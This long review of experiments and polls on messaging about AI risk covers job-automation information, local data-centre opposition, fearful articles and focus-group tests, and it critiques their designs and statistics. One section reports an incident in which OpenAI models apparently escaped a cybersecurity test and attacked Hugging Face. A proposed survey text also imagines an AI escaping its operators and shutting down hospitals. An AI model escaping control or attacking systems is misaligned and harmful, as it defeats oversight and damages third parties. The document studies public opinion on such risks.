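Few people's estimates were off by 50 points. Across the whole sample, support for redistribution rose by 0.22 SDs for every 100 points by which the figure exceeded a person's own estimate, plus 0.06 SDs for seeing any figure at all. Support would rise by about 0.10 SDs for someone who guessed 20% and saw 40%. The 0.22 estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.43, and redistribution was one of four summary measures. The evidence is therefore weaker than the paper's word "considerable" suggests.

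The experiment also suggests that ordinary surveys may overstate how much the fear of losing a job affects people's politics. Among people with similar jobs, incomes and personalities, those who believed they were certain to lose their jobs scored 0.87 SDs higher on support for redistribution than those who saw no risk. That is four times the effect of showing someone a figure 100 points higher. Most of the survey gap may exist because anxious people differ from others in ways that also affect their politics. But people may have moved their own estimates only a quarter of the way towards the figure they saw, in which case the whole gap could be causal. Asking for their estimates again after showing them the figure would help to distinguish these explanations.

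There were good reasons to doubt the figures, which came from a 2020 survey in which other workers had guessed their own risk. At least one participant who had guessed 0% saw a figure of 100%. An average that high almost certainly means that very few people in that occupation took the earlier survey. Golin and Rauh don't defend the figures as forecasts. They needed numbers that differed from what people believed, and rough ones were good enough for that. A campaigner who presented the figures to workers as estimates of their risk would be misleading those workers.

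Half of the people who saw a figure read that it came from expert economists at the University of Oxford, and half read that it reflected the opinion of people like them in similar jobs. This varied the social distance of the source while keeping the number the same. The effect on redistribution was 0.31 SDs per 100 points when the source was people in similar jobs and 0.14 when it was the experts, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

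The results on willingness to act are mixed. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, workers who received bad news said they were more likely to join a union, but no more likely to retrain or look for a different occupation. The bad news also made them somewhat more likely to say they wouldn't vote in the next election, an effect campaigners wouldn't want. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) describes an experiment by Lergetporer and colleagues in which workers did revise their training plans after learning how easily machines could do their work. A worker who learns that software can do her tasks has a reason to learn new ones, while learning that her colleagues are afraid gives her less guidance.

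### Why Zhang found nothing

Part of the answer may be that good and bad news cancel out. In Golin and Rauh's sample, the figure exceeded people's own estimates by only 2.4 points on average, so comparing everyone who saw a figure with everyone who didn't would give an effect of about 0.06 SDs. Even with more than 4,000 people, this comparison would reach significance only about half the time. Golin and Rauh therefore call Zhang's study inconclusive on policy, which is more cautious than saying that the information had no effect.

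The studies also measured different outcomes. Zhang asked about measures to prepare workers, whereas most of Golin and Rauh's questions concerned money for people who had lost their jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how parliaments debate AI and work, reviews earlier research and reports that workers facing automation tend to support compensation but not necessarily investment in skills. For example, a 55-year-old who expects to be replaced may reasonably prefer money to retraining.

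### A general message in three countries

General information about automation can calm people. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings on its likely effects on the labour market, and respondents became less concerned. Golin and Rauh explain that the findings were reassuring because they suggested automation would have no net effect on employment. The findings shifted people's policy preferences in opposite directions, depending on what they had believed beforehand.

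The largest experiment on a general message presented it as a politician's statement instead of research findings. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

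Each statement is a bundled treatment that combines a forecast with a policy promise. None mentions the reader's own occupation or risk. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so those who finished had at least taken in its content.

| Outcome, compared with reading nothing | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says politicians should intervene | −2.6 points | +4.0 points | +6.7 points |
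| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 points | +5.5 points | +12.1 points |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 points | −3.5 points | +0.8 points (not significant) |
| Own perceived risk of job loss | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and the pessimistic statement raised the share to about 71%. It is less clear what kind of intervention people wanted. They could select any number of policies from a list of nine, and all three statements slightly increased support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies. A speech about new jobs and higher productivity seems unlikely to make people want higher unemployment benefits, so reading anything about AI and work may have led them to tick more boxes. The exception was a tax on robots, which had clearly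 more support after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

The last row of the table matters most for campaigners who hope a general warning will feel personal. People who read that AI would destroy jobs thought the country needed protection, but they didn't think they were more likely to lose their own jobs. Golin and Rauh describe the same pattern in a 2022 experiment by Ladreit, where economy-wide information changed people's beliefs about the economy but not about their own occupations. However, Ladreit found no effect on policy preferences.

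Personal risk isn't always necessary to make people act. Most people over 65 have no job to lose, but in the study by Battiston and colleagues, the pessimistic statement raised their willingness to sign the petition for protecting workers by 7.7 percentage points. This is one subgroup among many, but the effect is about four standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. Job messages also did best with this age group in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

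### Petitions and lasting effects

According to the paper's subtitle, politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. This is true of the optimistic and balanced statements. But the estimated effect of the pessimistic statement is a small rise in signing, with a confidence interval from roughly −2 to +3 points, which gives no sign that a warning puts people off.

These figures refer to what people said they would do. Participants chose one of three petitions, each matching one of the statements, or refused them all. About 43% said they would sign, but only around 3% of the sample signed on Change.org, a public petition website. In the British trial by Social Change Lab, more than a quarter signed. Battiston and colleagues had to put the link at the end of the survey, and some people who were happy to tick a box probably didn't want to visit another website and sign in public. The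 researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether any statement changed how many people actually signed.

About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy preferences. With roughly 750 people per group, a comparison of two groups would usually detect a difference only if it was at least 7 points. If half of the original 6.7-point effect had remained, the comparison would have missed it about three times in four. Still, the result is no evidence that one reading has a lasting effect.

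### Why AI had not divided voters

Battiston and colleagues wanted to explain why AI had not become a polarising issue even though it worries so many people. They found that party programmes and party leaders' Facebook posts rarely mentioned AI or automation, although 66% of their control group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

Their explanation starts with how people reacted to statements they disagreed with. Before the experiment, participants had described in their own words how automation and AI were affecting jobs. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists, and the optimistic one lowered demand for intervention only among pessimists. Participants moved towards the middle instead of rejecting the other side's arguments and becoming more attached to their own, which is what one would expect on a polarising issue. The balanced petition attracted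 52% of the signatures on Change.org, and there was no angry bloc of voters for a populist party to appeal to.

The second part of the explanation is that parties don't know who will eventually win or lose from AI, so they don't know whose support to seek. Parties of the centre left usually respond to economic threats with redistribution, but the pessimistic statement did not create a distinct demand for it. Battiston and colleagues also cite Borwein and colleagues, who found that promises to protect workers win less support when the threat is technology than when it is offshoring.

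The first part of this explanation has a weakness, because the politician in the experiment had no name or party. Voters often take sides on an issue once they learn where their own party stands. The experiment can therefore show that the arguments alone don't divide people, but not what would happen if leading Democrats and Republicans adopted opposite arguments. Offering a balanced petition also made it easy to take a moderate position. In a real election, voters may find that neither party holds one.

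The moderation wasn't universal either, as the statements increased polarisation among people in occupations highly exposed to AI, people outside employment, education or training, and over-65s. If AI starts to displace many workers, more people may come to resemble the first group. The survey also took place just before the November 2024 US election, and Blue Rose Research found that AI has since become a more important issue to Americans.

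### Watching AI do your work, and using it yourself

Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025) that gave workers an unusually concrete message about their own occupations. Workers watched videos of language models performing the core task that those workers did most often in their jobs. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for classic redistribution.

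Golin and Rauh found nearly the reverse, with the clearest effects on redistribution. The treatments may have suggested different remedies, because a figure for the risk of losing a job makes people think about the lost income, while a video of a machine doing the work makes them think about the machine. If so, showing workers the technology would build more support for AI regulation than quoting them a probability.

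Using AI seems to affect people differently from watching it. Haslberger and colleagues recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023 and gave them three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

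Users were no more likely to expect to lose their jobs, and they were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. These results contradicted the researchers' prediction that users would become more afraid for their jobs and more hostile to AI. But users were more supportive of government help for workers, especially retraining, and placed themselves further to the left.

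The same half-hour with ChatGPT increased people's support for retraining and reduced their support for restricting AI, so "policy support" should not be treated as one outcome here. A treatment that helps a campaign for adult education would reduce support for a campaign to limit AI.

Haslberger and colleagues explain the combination by concern for society as a whole. Users expected to benefit from AI themselves but realised that others might not, and wanted the government to help them. They did not preregister this explanation, and their own results for different groups suggest another one. The share who feared losing their job to someone with better technological skills changed as follows:

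| Group | Did the tasks without ChatGPT | Used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No university degree | 6% | 14% |
| University degree | 11% | 8% |
| Men | 8% | 10% |
| Women | 13% | 7% |

People without degrees became more afraid, and their support for government help rose more than graduates' did. Women became less afraid, and their support for unemployment benefits fell by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while men's rose by the same amount. This is what we would expect if people were acting out of self-interest. Average fear may have stayed the same because fear rose in some groups and fell in others. The groups are small and several of the differences between them aren't significant, so the evidence is inconclusive. The researchers compared groups after the tasks and didn't track each person's estimate, so it's also unknown which individuals changed their minds.

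Another limitation is that the experiment ran in July 2023, when ChatGPT could tidy up an email but couldn't do a day's work unsupervised, as AI agents now often can. Someone who had an agent do her job for an afternoon might react more like the workers in Hartley and colleagues' survey, where heavier users of AI were more worried about losing their jobs to it.

### Is the personal message stronger?

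These studies don't show whether a personal message works better than a general one. Zhang used both general and job-specific information and found no effect on policy preferences from either. Golin and Rauh found that giving people a personal figure, rather than no figure, increased support for redistribution. Battiston and colleagues found that general statements increased demand for intervention compared with no statement. The effects in these last two experiments can't be compared directly because they asked different questions of different people, two and a half years apart.

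*Meeting the Coming Wave* lists slower technological change, AI regulation, job protection and investment in skills among the things citizens ask for besides compensation, so a fair comparison would need to measure support for several of these at once. A newer study, *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, partly does this. It corrects people's beliefs about the automation risk of their own jobs and examines the effect on economic anxiety and support for public policies. The study was on the programme of an April 2026 conference, but the published overview gives no results.

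In a direct test, researchers would first ask participants to estimate the risk to their own jobs, then randomly assign them to a general message, an occupational message, a personal message or no message. They could then compare responses across the groups among participants who had underestimated their risk. To detect an advantage of 0.10 SDs for the personal message, they would need about 1,570 such participants in each group. If 55% of participants underestimate their risk, as in Golin and Rauh's sample, the test would need about 2,850 people per group and 11,400 in total, almost exactly as many as Battiston and colleagues surveyed.

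## Messages about local consequences

A message can also bring an AI harm closer by placing it in the reader's own county instead of elsewhere in the country. Climate campaigners did this first, describing floods in a reader's town instead of melting ice in the Arctic. No published experiment appears to have varied only the location of an AI harm. Most of the evidence concerns data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. Nearly all of it measures whether people want one built, not how much they worry about AI.

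### The closest comparisons of place

*Americans hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (Global Strategy Group, 2026) reports an April 2026 poll of 1,003 registered American voters. 43% supported and 34% opposed building data centres in the United States, but only 35% supported and 44% opposed building them in their own community, so net support fell from +9 to −9.

The firm's memo doesn't mention splitting respondents at random, so the same people probably answered both questions, and their first answer may have influenced their second. The questions also describe different proposals, because a voter can get AI services from a data centre in another state without the noise she would hear from one at the end of her road. To test a local message, researchers would have to describe the same harm in both versions and change only where it happens.

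Poll respondents don't always expect worse effects locally than nationally. In Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), the net rating was more negative for the local economy (−20) than for the US economy (−9), but less negative for jobs in the community (−43) than for jobs in the country (−49).

Other comparisons change both the location and something else. The market research firm Escalent found in June 2026 that arguments about local economic benefits did better than arguments about America's competitiveness in AI. These arguments differ in the kind of benefit as well as its location, such as a job in town versus a national lead over China, and neither is about harms. AZ Big Media's *Data center design key factor for community support, report says* describes a survey of 600 Americans for Airedale by Modine, which sells cooling equipment to data centres.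 People preferred a data centre one mile away that brought jobs and faster internet to one eight miles away that brought nothing. The outlet concludes that proximity is not the problem, but showing that would require offering the same benefits at both distances.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz et al., 2025) comes closest to a randomised test of messages about local consequences. It surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023 and randomly gave some of them a prompt about children born in their community. The prompt had no significant effect (estimate 0.12, P = 0.127), but the implied confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.27, so an effect twice as large as the estimate remains possible. The prompt also changes the time frame, not just the place, because those children will live with AI for decades.

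The officials' other answers can't show whether they expected worse effects locally or nationally, because Hatz and colleagues asked about jobs, incomes, inequality and political polarisation in the officials' communities but about different outcomes for AI's broader effects. Compared with officials surveyed in 2022, those surveyed in 2023 were 0.31 points more pessimistic about local jobs on the answer scale and 0.37 points more supportive of AI regulation. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and could have changed both opinions without one causing the other.

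### Siting experiments that change something else

Researchers have run several randomised experiments on data centres, but none compared the same facility in two places. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, tested whether familiar comparisons change how people see a data centre's water and electricity use. In December 2025 they told 2,247 registered voters that a Microsoft data centre in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in one month. A third read only these figures. Another third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month, and the rest read that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes or a new aluminium smelter.

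More than 60% of participants opposed a data centre in their local area, and the comparisons made little difference. With about 750 people in each group and the weighting that Clark and Halsey used, the experiment would usually detect a difference only if it was at least 8 percentage points. The comparisons may also have increased opposition among some participants and reduced it among others, since a comparison with seven golf courses can make the water use sound modest.

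*How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* reports a German experiment that included a conjoint, in which people judge invented projects whose features vary at random. Participants strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and the operator's origin mattered a great deal even compared with substantial rises in electricity prices.

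Some polls have found that support for a data centre varies widely with the conditions attached to it. In Global Strategy Group's survey, net support for a local data centre rose from −9 to +31 if it ran on clean energy instead of fossil fuels. That 40-point swing is more than twice the 18-point gap between country and community. Climate Power (2026), a campaign group, found almost the same swing, from −16 to +25, without specifying a local site. According to the Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), net support rose by 31 points when voters learned that modern data centres recycle water. These questions make it fairly obvious how answers are expected to change, so they probably overstate how far a campaign could move people.

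### An experiment on AI's environmental impact

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, provide the best experimental evidence on how environmental messages affect views of AI. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. The two positive texts said that AI could reduce energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with other measures. The two negative texts said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland, and that AI's total demand could rival that of the Netherlands, Argentina or Sweden. One text of each kind cited a scientist and the other cited a news article.

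All the outcomes in the table use scales from −100 to 100, and the effects are differences from the control group:

| Outcome | Positive texts | Negative texts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
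| Expected effect of AI on humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |

The negative texts changed beliefs about the environment more than five times as much as they changed support for regulation. Support rose by 5.4 points, less than 3% of the scale's 200-point range. The control group already averaged about 42, which left less room for support to grow than if opinion had been neutral.

The evidence for the rise is also weaker than it looks. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted its direction in advance and used a one-sided test, which gave a P value of 0.027. The two-sided tests more usual in this field would give 0.054, just above the 5% threshold. The fall in support for subsidies was significant only when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The evidence that the positive texts raised support for subsidies is much stronger. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this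 rise was large because those texts and the subsidy both concerned energy use in buildings, while the negative texts were about AI in general. Whether a text cited a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

These texts describe a concrete harm, with figures and familiar countries, but the experiment doesn't test whether the harm's location matters. No participant read that a data centre would raise bills in their county, and no two groups read about the same harm in different places. The manipulation check confirmed that participants understood the message about AI's environmental impact, but not that the harm felt close to them. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of concreteness, because it had no vague version of the negative text.

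The last row of the table matters most for campaigners against dangerous AI. People who read about electricity use became more pessimistic about what AI will do to humanity, so a complaint about one harm can make people more negative about AI as a whole. But a text comparing AI's electricity use to Ireland's had this effect without any local detail. The question about humanity was also too general to show whether participants had become more worried about losing control of AI or were thinking of climate change.

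### What opposition to data centres shows

Americans tend to oppose having data centres nearby. *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant* (Gioino, 2026) reports a March 2026 Gallup survey in which 71% opposed a local AI data centre and 53% opposed a local nuclear plant. *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (ITIF, 2026) reports that in August, data centres were the least popular of ten kinds of local development, with 26% in favour and 46% against.

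The level of opposition depends heavily on the question. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that only 32% were opposed in a YouGov survey from November 2025. Clark and Halsey also used YouGov a month later and found over 60% opposed. They had first told everyone how much water and electricity a data centre can use, which may explain part of the gap.

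Many opponents of data centres also take action. By May 2026, *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) had counted more than 50 counties with bans, most of them temporary, and at least 88 cancelled projects since 2021. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 40% of 1,000 adults said they would consider signing a petition against a data centre in their community. Far fewer would probably sign one, judging by the response to the petitions on AI and jobs that Battiston and colleagues offered.

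A local message may not make people more worried about dangerous AI, because most objections to data centres don't depend on AI being dangerous. In the March survey by Clark and colleagues, more than 45% named electricity use as their main environmental concern and 27% named water use. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) found that expected effects on the quality of local life mattered more than electricity prices in explaining support.

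Local harms and loss of control also have different remedies. A county can solve its local problem by sending the project to the next county, but that does nothing to prevent a loss of control. Payment can also reduce local opposition. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), conducted for the University of Virginia, asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22% wanted more than $1 million. Presumably, few people would accept $10,000 if they expected the data centre to produce a system that might kill their children.

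Changes over time are more informative than any single poll. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) compares a survey from February and March 2026 with one of 1,320 adults in June and July. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to affect the country negatively went from 42% to 39%, not a significant change, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. If the spring survey was about as precise as the summer one, the data rule out a rise of more than about 2 points in negative expectations. Other news could have offset a small spillover from the data-centre disputes, but the surveys show no sign of a large one.

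Expecting AI to harm the country is also more closely related to AI use than opposing a local data centre is. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. In the same two groups, 64% and 60% opposed a local data centre.

There is some evidence on the other side. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. It concludes that people judge the other facilities on their merits but judge a data centre by their opinion of the AI industry. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that 57% of likely voters opposed a local data centre without AI-specific rules and 38% opposed one with safety guardrails. These results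 suggest that some opponents object to AI itself. If so, dislike of AI leads people to oppose the building, and it doesn't follow that hearing about the building makes them fear AI.

Living near a data centre doesn't seem to make people hostile to data centres, either. Global Strategy Group found that people in counties with existing data centres had views similar to the general population's. Rural residents of counties with a disputed project were the most hostile, with 46% viewing data centres unfavourably, compared with 35% nationally. Disputes may turn people against data centres, or they may arise where people already dislike them.

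### An experiment that would separate place from harm

A two-by-two experiment could vary the place and the type of harm independently. Each participant would read one of four warnings:

| | Reader's own county | Similar county in another state |
|---|---|---|
| Higher bills | A data centre could raise household electricity bills there by $20 a month | The same |
| Loss of control | An AI system could escape its operators' control and shut down the hospitals there for a week | The same |

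The distant version should name another county rather than "the country". A national harm is larger than a local one and includes the reader's county, so naming the country would change the severity and the reader's personal risk as well as the distance. For the same reason, the dangerous-AI message describes a local disaster rather than extinction, which would happen everywhere.

Everyone would answer the same questions about both harms, including how worried they are about losing control of AI, whether they support mandatory safety tests and whether they will sign a petition. They would also say how near, likely and severe the harm seemed. The effect of place on the dangerous-AI message is then:

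effect of place = worry after the local loss-of-control text − worry after the distant one

The same subtraction for the two texts on electricity bills shows whether a local complaint makes people more afraid of dangerous AI than a distant one does. A control group that reads nothing would show whether either text raises that fear at all. Campaigners need to know this before they build a movement around data centres.

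To detect an effect of 0.10 SDs within one type of harm, the experiment would need about 7,850 people across the four message groups and the control group. Detecting a difference of 0.10 SDs between the effect of place for one harm and its effect for the other would take about 3,140 people in each of the four message groups, or roughly 12,500 in all.

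## Frightening articles and real incidents as ways to make catastrophe believable

Messages about data centres and electricity bills make AI feel closer by focusing on a smaller harm. Campaigners who mainly fear extinction or loss of control may prefer to keep writing about catastrophe but make it feel more real. They can write a more frightening article, tell one victim's story, or describe something an AI system has already done. Hoes and Gilardi found that just reading headlines can make catastrophe more believable, but they didn't vary how frightening or real the catastrophe seemed.

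### A fearful article and a hopeful one

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI risk, or none. All three articles explained that AI is advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misuse them or lose control of them. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

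| Outcome | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Belief | Highest after the fearful article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| A federal agency to regulate AI | Policy support | Higher after all three articles, with no significant differences between them |
| A six-month pause in some AI development | Policy support | Largest effect from the fearful article |
| Plans to read or talk about AI risk | Willingness to act | Slightly higher after the fearful and hopeful articles |

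Participants rated existential risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). In the control group 2% gave it a 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 6 of 300 people in the control group and 27 of 300 in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 3 to 11 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The fearful article also cut the share giving the lowest rating to a third of the control group's.

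Support for a regulator was highest after the hopeful article, but its lead was not significant. With 300 people per group, a gap between two articles has to reach about 0.16 SDs to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed an advantage of 0.10 SDs for either hope or fear. It therefore can't show whether hope is better than fear at building support for regulation.

### Credibility and the belief that regulation works

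Roniger also asked readers which emotions they had felt and how credible they found the article. She used the answers in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a message's effect passes through an intermediate step such as fear. In its simplest form:

effect through fear = effect of the article on fear × extra perceived risk per point of fear

The fearful article raised perceived risk mainly by making readers afraid, but they also found it less credible, which reduced the effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that the article raised fear by 1.5 points and each point of fear went with 0.4 points more perceived risk, for a gain of 0.6 points. If the article also lowered credibility by 0.5 points, and each point of credibility went with 0.2 points more perceived risk, the loss would be 0.1 and the net gain 0.5. An article can therefore lose credibility and still be the most effective.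 If a very early date makes a warning less credible, as Menon and Zhang suggested, the warning could still raise concern in the same way.

The weak point is the second half of the multiplication, because the experiment randomized who read the fearful article but not who felt afraid while reading it. Someone who already thought AI was dangerous would probably feel more fear and also rate the risk higher, so the analysis would count some of the influence of that prior belief as an effect of fear.

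Support for regulation seemed to depend even more on believing it would work than on fear. People who felt more fear supported a regulator more, so the hopeful article's small lead did not come simply from replacing fear with hope. Roniger attributes the lead at least partly to readers finding the hopeful article more credible and becoming more confident that regulation would work. This resembles Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, which *Fear and collective efficacy under abstract risk* applies to AI safety. In Witte's model, frightening messages lead to constructive action only if people think the threat is serious and believe a response would work.

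The fearful article raised support for a regulator without describing any solutions. This may not contradict that model, because the survey question compared the proposed agency to the US agency that approves drugs and medical devices. Readers could have already had confidence in regulators, or gained it from the question.

People who felt more hopeful, however, were less supportive of a pause. That makes sense if they had just read that efforts to reduce the risk were going well. A campaigner for a pause therefore has some reason to leave out the good news, while a campaigner for a regulator may gain from explaining how it would prevent a disaster.

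Roniger doesn't think solid recommendations can rest on this study alone. She wrote the articles and acknowledges that they differ in more than emotion, so any difference in their effects may not be due to emotion alone. She also says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose between statistical analyses.

Americans also seem more inclined to fear AI now. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. That question is too different from Roniger's to measure a trend. But if a control group today were more worried, a frightening article would have less room to raise ratings.

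### One victim instead of a statistic

Catastrophe is hard to picture partly because it has no particular victim. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment on this problem, led by Tabi Ward. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read a short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story was about a single victim, and the other gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Ward's team drafted the stories with ChatGPT in 2023 and edited them for consistency.

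Concern rose after every story, and significantly more after the versions with a single victim. With about 900 people per version, a difference of only 0.1 SDs would be statistically significant, so the extra increase may be small. Participants rated the single-victim versions as more vivid, and once the researchers accounted for vividness and perceived control, no significant difference in concern remained. This mediation analysis has the same weakness as Roniger's.

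The most compelling story followed a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only hypothetical story, since the others came from news reports. People can evidently find a hypothetical event compelling if it happens to a particular person. But a nerve agent is far deadlier than a deepfake, so the result doesn't show that hypothetical stories are as compelling as real ones. Trippenbach and colleagues raised the difficulty that extinction leaves nobody to rescue. The result suggests that writers can get around this by describing the first hours of a catastrophe through one person.

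### From company leaders' warnings to a real incident

Engagious drew a stronger conclusion about real events. In the script for its July 2026 dial tests, the reason given for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the August round, the firm replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the account had "a sizable persuasive effect", and dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

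An incident might persuade people who ignore a warning, because an event that has already happened is harder to dismiss and easier to remember. Listeners can treat a forecast as speculation, or suspect that a company head who warns of danger is advertising how powerful his product is.

Distrust of the speakers may be only part of the explanation. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found in May that many respondents found Musk's warnings about AI convincing, although most did not trust him to manage the risk.

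The incident seems to have changed belief in catastrophe more than support for policy. The new script could add little support because participants in the July round already backed all six measures that Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

In August some liberals doubted that the rules would work, because companies might flout them or the government might enforce them badly. One woman asked who was regulating the regulators. If Roniger is right that believing in a remedy is important, an account of a leading company losing control of its own models is risky for campaigners, because it could make people more afraid and also less confident that anybody can keep AI under control. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to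 "more regulation" in both rounds.

### Why two rounds of focus groups are not an experiment

Between July and August, Engagious removed the company leaders from the script, added the incident and acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. It also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, with a more successful one, that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have made the script more persuasive. Dropping Musk might have helped with some listeners even if nothing had replaced him.

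The script's acknowledgement of science fiction is a serious alternative explanation. In August participants mentioned *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and Engagious suggests that the new wording may have prompted these references. Admitting how strange the danger sounds may disarm a sceptic who was about to say the same.

The two audiences also heard their scripts at different times, and people were not randomly assigned to a script. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, a week before the first round, and the story continued to develop afterwards. Someone who had missed it could still have arrived in August more worried about AI because of other news or conversations with friends.

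Chance differences can be large in small groups. Engagious doesn't publish the size of its groups, but if each round had 20 conservatives in two groups of ten, the minimum detectable effect would be 2.8 × √(2/20), or about 0.89 SDs, even with random assignment. That is more than three times the likely effect of Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines on the perceived capability of AI.

People in a focus group can also influence one another, so ten participants provide less information than ten strangers answering alone. Researchers allow for this with the formula:

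effective number of people = actual number / (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups)

With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 20 conservatives count as 20 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 10.5, independent people, and the minimum detectable effect rises to about 1.2 standard deviations. One talkative participant who finds the incident terrifying could account for much of the difference between two rounds.

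Dial scores may also be a poor guide to persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people's ratings of the quality of political content don't necessarily match how persuasive it is.

The August result is still useful to a scriptwriter because conservatives who had resisted one argument accepted another. To test whether it mattered that the event was real, researchers could describe the same sequence of actions to two groups, telling one that it had happened and the other that experts consider it possible. Detecting a difference of 0.15 SDs among conservatives would take about 700 of them in each group. No such test of the Hugging Face account appears to have been published.

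### When people report their own change of mind

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports the most impressive figure in this area but has the weakest design. Wilson gave one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risk to 100 Americans, 80 from Prolific and 20 from among his friends and family. Afterwards, 79% reported more concern, and 80% said the text had made them more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that influencing public opinion on AI risk is highly tractable.

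The answer options made this result more likely. Participants could say they were less concerned, unchanged, or slightly, moderately or much more concerned. Three of the five options counted as an increase, so 60% of people who clicked at random would have reported one. Most participants presumably didn't click at random, but someone who wanted to give a mild, agreeable answer would also have picked "slightly more concerned", the option 27% chose.

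More fundamentally, people often answer a question about change by reporting their overall opinion. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) cite a 2017 Alabama poll about Roy Moore, a Senate candidate accused of sexual misconduct. When asked how the allegations affected their support, 29% of voters said they were now more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock argue that these voters meant they supported him anyway. In their experiments, letting people state their opinion before asking how it had changed substantially reduced how much they exaggerated the change.

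The same thing could have happened in Wilson's pilot. If 60 of the 100 participants were already worried about AI and ticked "more concerned" to express that worry, and the texts increased the concern of 19 others, the result would be 79%, although the texts had made only 19% more concerned. A control group would reveal the difference, because its members would be just as likely to have been worried beforehand.

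Graham and Coppock recommend a two-step alternative, in which researchers ask people for their current opinion and then ask what they would have answered had they not known the information. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* compared the two methods in a survey about a new COVID variant. When asked directly, 39% said they were more concerned, but the two-step method put the figure at 17%. The size of the exaggeration varies with the topic and wording, so Wilson's 79% can't simply be halved.

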